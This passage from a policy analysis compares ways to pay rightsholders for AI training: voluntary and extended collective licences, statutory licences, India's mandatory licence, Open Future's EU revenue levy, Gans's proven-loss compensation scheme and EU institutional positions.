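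A country could equalise the burden by requiring foreign developers to comply before they sell their models there. The UK government considered this, but warned that some might delay releasing their models or leave the market. Local start-ups, which the rule is meant to protect, could then lose access to models they build on.

### Advantages outside the licence

Even a cheap licence would leave intact most of a frontier developer's advantages, the largest of which is computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. The $200 million fee in the example would be 0.025% of that.

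Training data has been a small part of the cost of developing AI. The UK government cites estimates that the global market for AI training datasets was worth £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1% of investment in AI. This figure understates what developers might spend if they had to pay for all their data, because much of the text they have trained on was unlicensed. But it suggests that cheaper data alone would not allow a start-up to catch up with established developers.

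Large platforms also have data that nobody else can buy. The UK government points out that established firms may control social media platforms, or have agreements with them, and can train on what users post there. The platforms' terms often permit this, so under an extended licence the platforms would not pay for this data and their rivals would not gain access to it.

Synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, can also give established developers an advantage. A company with a strong model and plenty of computing power can produce a lot of it without copying new works. Newcomers can do the same with an open-weight model, but that model may be weaker, and they may have less money to run it.

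Old copies of the web also give established developers an advantage. The UK government cites an estimate that 79% of top news sites now use some protection against AI crawlers. A developer that collected those sites' articles in 2021 may still have them. Under an extended licence, it could use its copies at once, while a newcomer would have permission to use articles it could not download. Public archives of web pages, such as Common Crawl, reduce this gap but do not contain everything.

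A licensing organisation could help start-ups by supplying the works along with the licence, as Norway's National Library can do for companies that have permission. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for a European commons of training data, intended to help newcomers compete with established firms. Such a collection could be more useful to a start-up than a discount on the licence fee.

### Developers that trained before the fee

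A new fee can also protect companies that trained their models before it existed. Suppose a licence starts in 2027 and costs $15 million for each model trained from scratch. An established company trained its model in 2026, before the fee applied, and will replace it in 2029. A newcomer trains its first model in 2027, so it owes $15 million before it has any customers. The established company pays no fee for those two years and can use the savings to cut prices or improve its product.

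The advantage would shrink once the older company had to pay for its own new model, especially in fields such as news, where old data soon loses value. The advantage would last longer if the company could keep updating the 2026 model and pay only for newly copied text. A rule like STIM's, which requires a new licence for any further training, would limit such updates.

Charging for models in use would treat the newcomer and the established company more equally. If each paid $5 million a year to offer a model, both would owe $15 million over 2027–2029. This would also spread the newcomer's cost over three years. However, the legal basis for such a charge is uncertain.

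Claims for past training would remove more of the head start that developers gained by training on unlicensed work, but they could also burden small developers that have already trained models. A large company can settle such a claim from its reserves, as Anthropic did over pirated books.

Newcomers may be able to share established developers' head start under a licence like Norway's, which does not charge for an existing model's earlier training. A start-up could begin with an open-weight model from 2026 and pay only for the training it added. Authors would get nothing for the earlier training, and the start-up would depend on another company having released its model.

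An organisation could instead give every new AI service a reduced tariff for its first few years. If the discount depended on the age and revenue of the service, it would probably meet the EU's requirement for objective criteria. The organisation would need to treat a company's related services as one, or a frontier developer could claim the discount by launching its next model under a new name.

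## Voluntary licences, statutory licences and levies compared

A discount for start-ups does little for authors or for competition if the largest developers never sign the licence. OpenAI refused to take part in mediation in Denmark, and under an extended licence the licensing organisation cannot make such a company pay. A statutory licence or a levy would make payment compulsory. A voluntary collective licence also depends on the developer's consent and covers fewer works than an extended one, but it needs no new law. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposes letting developers train on anything and making them compensate creators who can prove large losses.

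The table describes the usual form of each scheme.

| | Voluntary collective licence | Extended collective licence | Statutory licence | Levy | Gans's compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose works it covers | Works whose rightsholders have agreed | Members' works and similar works by non-members | All works of the kinds named in the law | All works of the kinds named in the law | All works |
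| Who may refuse | Rightsholders, the organisation and the developer | Rightsholders (usually by withdrawing), the organisation and the developer | Only the developer, by not using the works | Only the developer, by not selling the product | Only the developer, by not offering the model |
| Who sets the price | The organisation and the developer | The organisation and the developer | An authority or tribunal | Legislators | A court, based on each creator's losses |
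| Who can be made to pay | Only developers that have signed | Only developers that have signed | Developers that use the works in the country | Companies that sell the product in the country | Developers whose models cause large losses |
| Models trained abroad | Covered if members have granted worldwide rights | Training not covered | Training not covered | Covered if the company sells access locally | Depends on the statute |

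Levies differ most from licences in their treatment of foreign training, because a levy can apply to local sales wherever the copying took place.

The evidence for these options is uneven. STIM has sold a voluntary licence for AI music, and Norway's newspapers have licensed a public library to train AI on their content. A statutory licence ranked first in Peukert's economic model. Gans has modelled his scheme too, but nobody has tried it.

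### The British and American licences

In April 2025 the British organisations for publishers and authors agreed to let the Copyright Licensing Agency develop a collective licence for generative AI, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). The licence covers only text, which developers could use for training, for fine-tuning a finished model and for retrieval-augmented generation. It is therefore broader than Norway's newspaper agreement and better suited to a market that is shifting towards live access.

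CLA promised the licence for the third quarter of 2025 but missed that date. Serena Dederding, its general counsel, told a UK Parliament committee that CLA aimed to launch it in the next year. Copyright Agency reported that the publishers' organisation opened the first stage in March 2026 by inviting publishers to opt in. It is unclear whether any developer has bought the licence since.

CLA wants to help rightsholders who cannot negotiate their own deals, but as Wolters Kluwer points out, these rightsholders are the least likely to hear about an opt-in scheme or have time to join it. At the 0.07% opt-in rate for the LAION picture collection, a scheme open to ten million rightsholders would attract 7,000. CLA will probably do better, because it offers money and a publisher can opt in with a whole catalogue. Even so, an opt-in licence seems unlikely to cover most of the web.

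The American equivalent is also at an early stage. The Copyright Clearance Center already licenses companies to use works in their internal AI systems. Its *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing* announces a further licence for organisations that train models for use by outsiders, but gives no price or launch date and names no customers. American developers also have less reason to buy a licence than developers training in Britain, because they can argue fair use.

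Voluntary licences with named customers are smaller or cover uses other than training. Songfox bought STIM's music licence. Yahoo signed with the Internet Licensing Collective for AI search. Guaglione reports that the payments depend on how an AI product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher, so an article used only to check a fact might earn less.

British rightsholders have defended the copyright law that CLA's licences depend on. CLA reports that 88% of respondents to the government's online survey wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, while 3% backed the government's preferred exception with reservations. People with a stake in copyright are the most likely to answer such a survey, so these figures are weak evidence of public opinion. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee also urged the government to rule out that exception and put licensing first, according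 to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026).

### Statutory licences

A statutory licence would cover the small rightsholders whom an opt-in scheme misses, and no rightsholder could hold out for a higher price. Australia already has statutory licences for education and government. According to *Collective licensing for AI*, Copyright Agency is discussing with both sectors which AI activities those licences allow. An Australian school might therefore need no new licence for some uses that required a new approval in Denmark.

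Training general-purpose models is a much larger use, and a statutory licence for it would have to pass the three-step test. According to Wolters Kluwer, a licence narrow enough to pass the test might be too narrow to protect developers, while a broader one might fail it.

A licence covering a vast number of works could still pass the three-step test. Exceptions for private copying also cover a vast number of works and have passed it, so it matters more whether the law defines the permitted use precisely. A licence limited to training copies would probably not conflict with normal exploitation either, since a single work in an enormous collection earns very little from training. But developers would still be liable for memorised text. Extending the licence to a model's answers would remove that liability, but it would also let the model compete directly with the works.

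Authors would also lose the power to refuse, which they have under the existing exception. Payment may adequately compensate a novelist who mainly wants the income, but it does not help one who objects to the technology.

Mandatory collective management is a slightly milder option. Authors could exercise their rights only through an organisation, but the organisation could still refuse to license a developer.

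Wolters Kluwer also objects to the timing of upfront payments, citing a warning by the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben that they impose costs at the wrong stage and may hold back the innovation they depend on. A statutory licence could avoid this by charging a share of later revenue.

### India's mandatory licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published such a plan in December 2025. The European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) reports that the department's committee rejected an exception for free text and data mining and called its alternative "One Nation, One License, One Payment".

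Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* describes a mandatory payment linked to revenue, which collective management organisations would distribute to registered rightsholders. A start-up would pay little until it had customers. Limiting payment to registered rightsholders would also keep costs down, but it would exclude many of the people the Anthropic settlement excluded. A popular blogger could not refuse to let developers train on her blog, and she would get nothing unless she registered. Critics might also object that the registration requirement amounts to a formality under the Berne Convention. Bot Populi complains that the plan ignores the wider information commons, including projects such as Wikipedia.

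It is unclear how far the Indian government has taken the plan since, and a court case may have changed its prospects. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a presentation for Creative Commons, lists the outcome of the news agency ANI's lawsuit against OpenAI as "Training is fair dealing" (India's counterpart to fair use). The presentation does not identify the court or indicate whether the decision is final.

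If the decision stands, developers can train without paying, so they have less reason to support a mandatory licence. Authors have more reason to accept one, even though they would lose the power to refuse.

### A levy on access to models

Open Future, the think tank that proposed exempting open models from payment, published a more detailed plan, *Sharing the Value of AI training*, on 10 November 2026. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of that revenue into a single European fund, regardless of where they trained the models. In return, rightsholders could no longer reserve publicly available works under the text and data mining exception.

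Suppose an American developer trains a model in Texas and earns €500 million a year by selling access to it in the EU. At an assumed rate of 2%, it would owe €10 million.

Research and the release of open-source models would be free, but a company that sold access to an open model would have to pay. A company that built a model into its own search engine, without selling access separately, would be harder to charge. Open Future seems to want to treat this use as if the company had sold access, but has not settled how to measure it.

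Under the levy, rightsholders who wanted to keep their works out of training would have to put them behind a paywall or another access control. Newspapers with subscribers already do this and could go on selling licences. They could also still charge for live access, because the levy does not cover retrieval-augmented generation. But a blogger who wants readers and no AI training would be worse off than under an extended licence, because she could not block developers without blocking readers too. If many people in her position restricted access, the open web would shrink.

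Most of the money would go to creators and rightsholders through collective management organisations, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Authors and performers could not legally waive their right to payment, so a publisher could not take it away in a contract. This partly answers Izyumenko's objection that AI fees may bypass creators.

A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. This follows *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), which proposes funding the whole information ecosystem instead of concentrating on individual creators' rights. Paying a few thousand institutions would also be fairly cheap, but the creators' share would be as hard to distribute as any licence fee.

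Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs but takes sole responsibility for the plan. Mistral, a French company, had called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Under Open Future's version, Mistral would have to pay the levy but would gain access to works that it must now leave out, and its larger American rivals would pay the same rate on their European sales. A modest levy might also prevent something more expensive, such as the 5–7% of global turnover that Voss suggested.

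### Paying only for proven losses

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which developers and copyright holders cannot negotiate because training uses so much content. Full copyright protects creators from harm but can make AI models worse, while no copyright does the reverse. Gans finds that deciding on payment after the AI model is in use can produce higher expected welfare than either full copyright or none.

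He turned this into a policy proposal in an essay published on 28 October 2026. Under the proposal, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Involuntary Credit*, creators could not stop developers from training on their works. A creator whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover the difference between what she earns and what she would have earned if the AI had never existed. American courts would no longer be able to award fixed damages per work for training copies.

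Suppose the threshold is $10,000. A novelist who would have earned $40,000 earns $28,000 because of AI, so she can claim the full $12,000. A photographer who loses $8,000 gets nothing. If a thousand photographers each lose $8,000, the developer owes them nothing, even though their losses total $8 million.

Even the novelist might not file a claim, because if she has to pay an expert $15,000 to prove her loss and can't recover the fee, she ends up $3,000 worse off by winning. Gans concedes that claims are costly and that smaller creators may struggle to get what they are owed. In working versions of his model, he avoids the problem by assuming that everyone can see each creator's losses after the AI model launches. In reality, even good market studies don't establish individual losses. Goldberg's estimate of lost image sales, for example, is an average, so it cannot show how much any one photographer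 lost.

The assumption about negotiation matters just as much for extended licensing. If one organisation can negotiate for a whole field, bargaining becomes possible there, and Gans's comparison omits a realistic alternative. Brinsa reports that Gans supports licensing where bargaining can work. His scheme therefore makes most sense for web pages and forum posts that no organisation represents, although the people who wrote them are among the least likely to have losses above the threshold.

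There is also a political risk. Gans has submitted his argument to the court in the New York Times and Authors Guild litigation against OpenAI. A court can find that training is fair use, but Congress would have to create the compensation. Brinsa fears that creators could lose their claims over training without getting the compensation.

### Where the European institutions stand

The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026, a non-binding request to the Commission, calls for voluntary collective agreements in each sector. The EU Intellectual Property Office would support these agreements and manage reservations. According to Wolters Kluwer, Parliament also wants developers to disclose their training data fully, and the law to presume infringement if they don't. Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026) describes a proposed register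 of every copyrighted work used in training, showing whether the artist has opted out. Since copyright covers nearly every original web page, a full register could have billions of entries.

National governments are somewhat more favourable towards extended licensing. Denmark sent its questionnaire to the other member states in June 2025, and twenty countries answered the questions about AI licensing. The draft summary, the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), reports that most are positive about extended licences if they are voluntary and sector-specific, and that five had no official position.

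Requiring an extended licence to be voluntary is awkward, because the licence covers rightsholders who never agreed to it. Four governments reported that collective management organisations supported extended licensing, while other rightsholders, large and small, were divided. The organisations' support is unsurprising, since they would sell the licences. In one country, almost everyone the government heard from opposed the idea.

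Governments were more reluctant to force developers to sign licences. Thirteen either opposed a duty to conclude licences or had no position on it. The same was true of nine for arbitration and seven for mandatory collective management. The summary counts opponents and undecided governments together, so the number opposed may be much smaller.

The questionnaire also covered the special right that press publishers gained in 2019. The replies describe what comes closest to a trial of extended licensing with large online platforms. One country authorised an organisation to grant extended licences for press publications. The culture ministry then rejected its tariffs, several publishers withdrew their mandates, and the organisation asked to give up its authorisation. Two other countries had rules for collective licences, but the platforms seemed uninterested.

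One platform made agreements covering more than 5,000 publications in 24 EU countries. Most governments that knew of such agreements described them as individual, and several said the platforms offered standard terms. So a large company that wants permission from publishers can apparently get it without a collective licensing organisation, and can write the terms itself.

The Commission was still consulting in November 2026. It says it wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI developers to access protected works. Open Future argues that measures for one aim tend to harm the other, because stricter reservations restrict access and broader exceptions leave rightsholders unpaid. It concludes that only a collective solution can serve both aims.

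### Extended licensing as a compromise

Wolters Kluwer thinks extended collective licensing could become the most balanced compromise. It would cover far more works than CLA's opt-in licence, so developers would face less risk of infringement. Unlike India's mandatory licence, it would let authors refuse and leave the price to negotiation. These features also give it a better chance of passing the three-step test than a broad statutory licence.

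Extended collective licensing shares weaknesses with both voluntary and statutory licences. As with a voluntary licence, the developer can refuse the deal, the owners of the most valuable works can stay out, and enough authors have to join an organisation before it can license anything. As with a statutory licence, developers use the works of people who never gave permission, and somebody has to find those people and pay them. Authors strongly opposed the Spanish government's draft decree even though it let them withdraw.

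Some objections are easier to meet than others. Wolters Kluwer warns that developers with direct licences may have to pay twice for the same works. Suppose an organisation charges €20 million for a collection, and a fifth of the collection's value comes from a publisher the developer already pays. The organisation could reduce the fee to €16 million and leave that publisher out when distributing the money. An EU-wide licence would replace the patchwork of national ones, but it would require new EU legislation.

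Wolters Kluwer would rather build automated systems for voluntary licences, modelled on online advertising, which handles billions of tiny transactions a day. That could make licensing cheap for websites that take part. But abandoned websites would never join, and developers have a much poorer idea of what a page of training text is worth than advertisers have of a page view.

Developers can refuse to take a licence, and this is the hardest problem to solve without giving up negotiation. Legislators could impose a levy on developers' EU revenue and let them deduct what they pay for collective licences, so that a company that refused to negotiate would still have to pay. But the levy would largely determine the price of the licence. With a levy of 2%, no developer would agree to pay 3% for the same permission, and few organisations would settle for 1%. The two sides would have more to negotiate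 over if the licence also covered things the levy did not, such as memorised text or articles behind a paywall.
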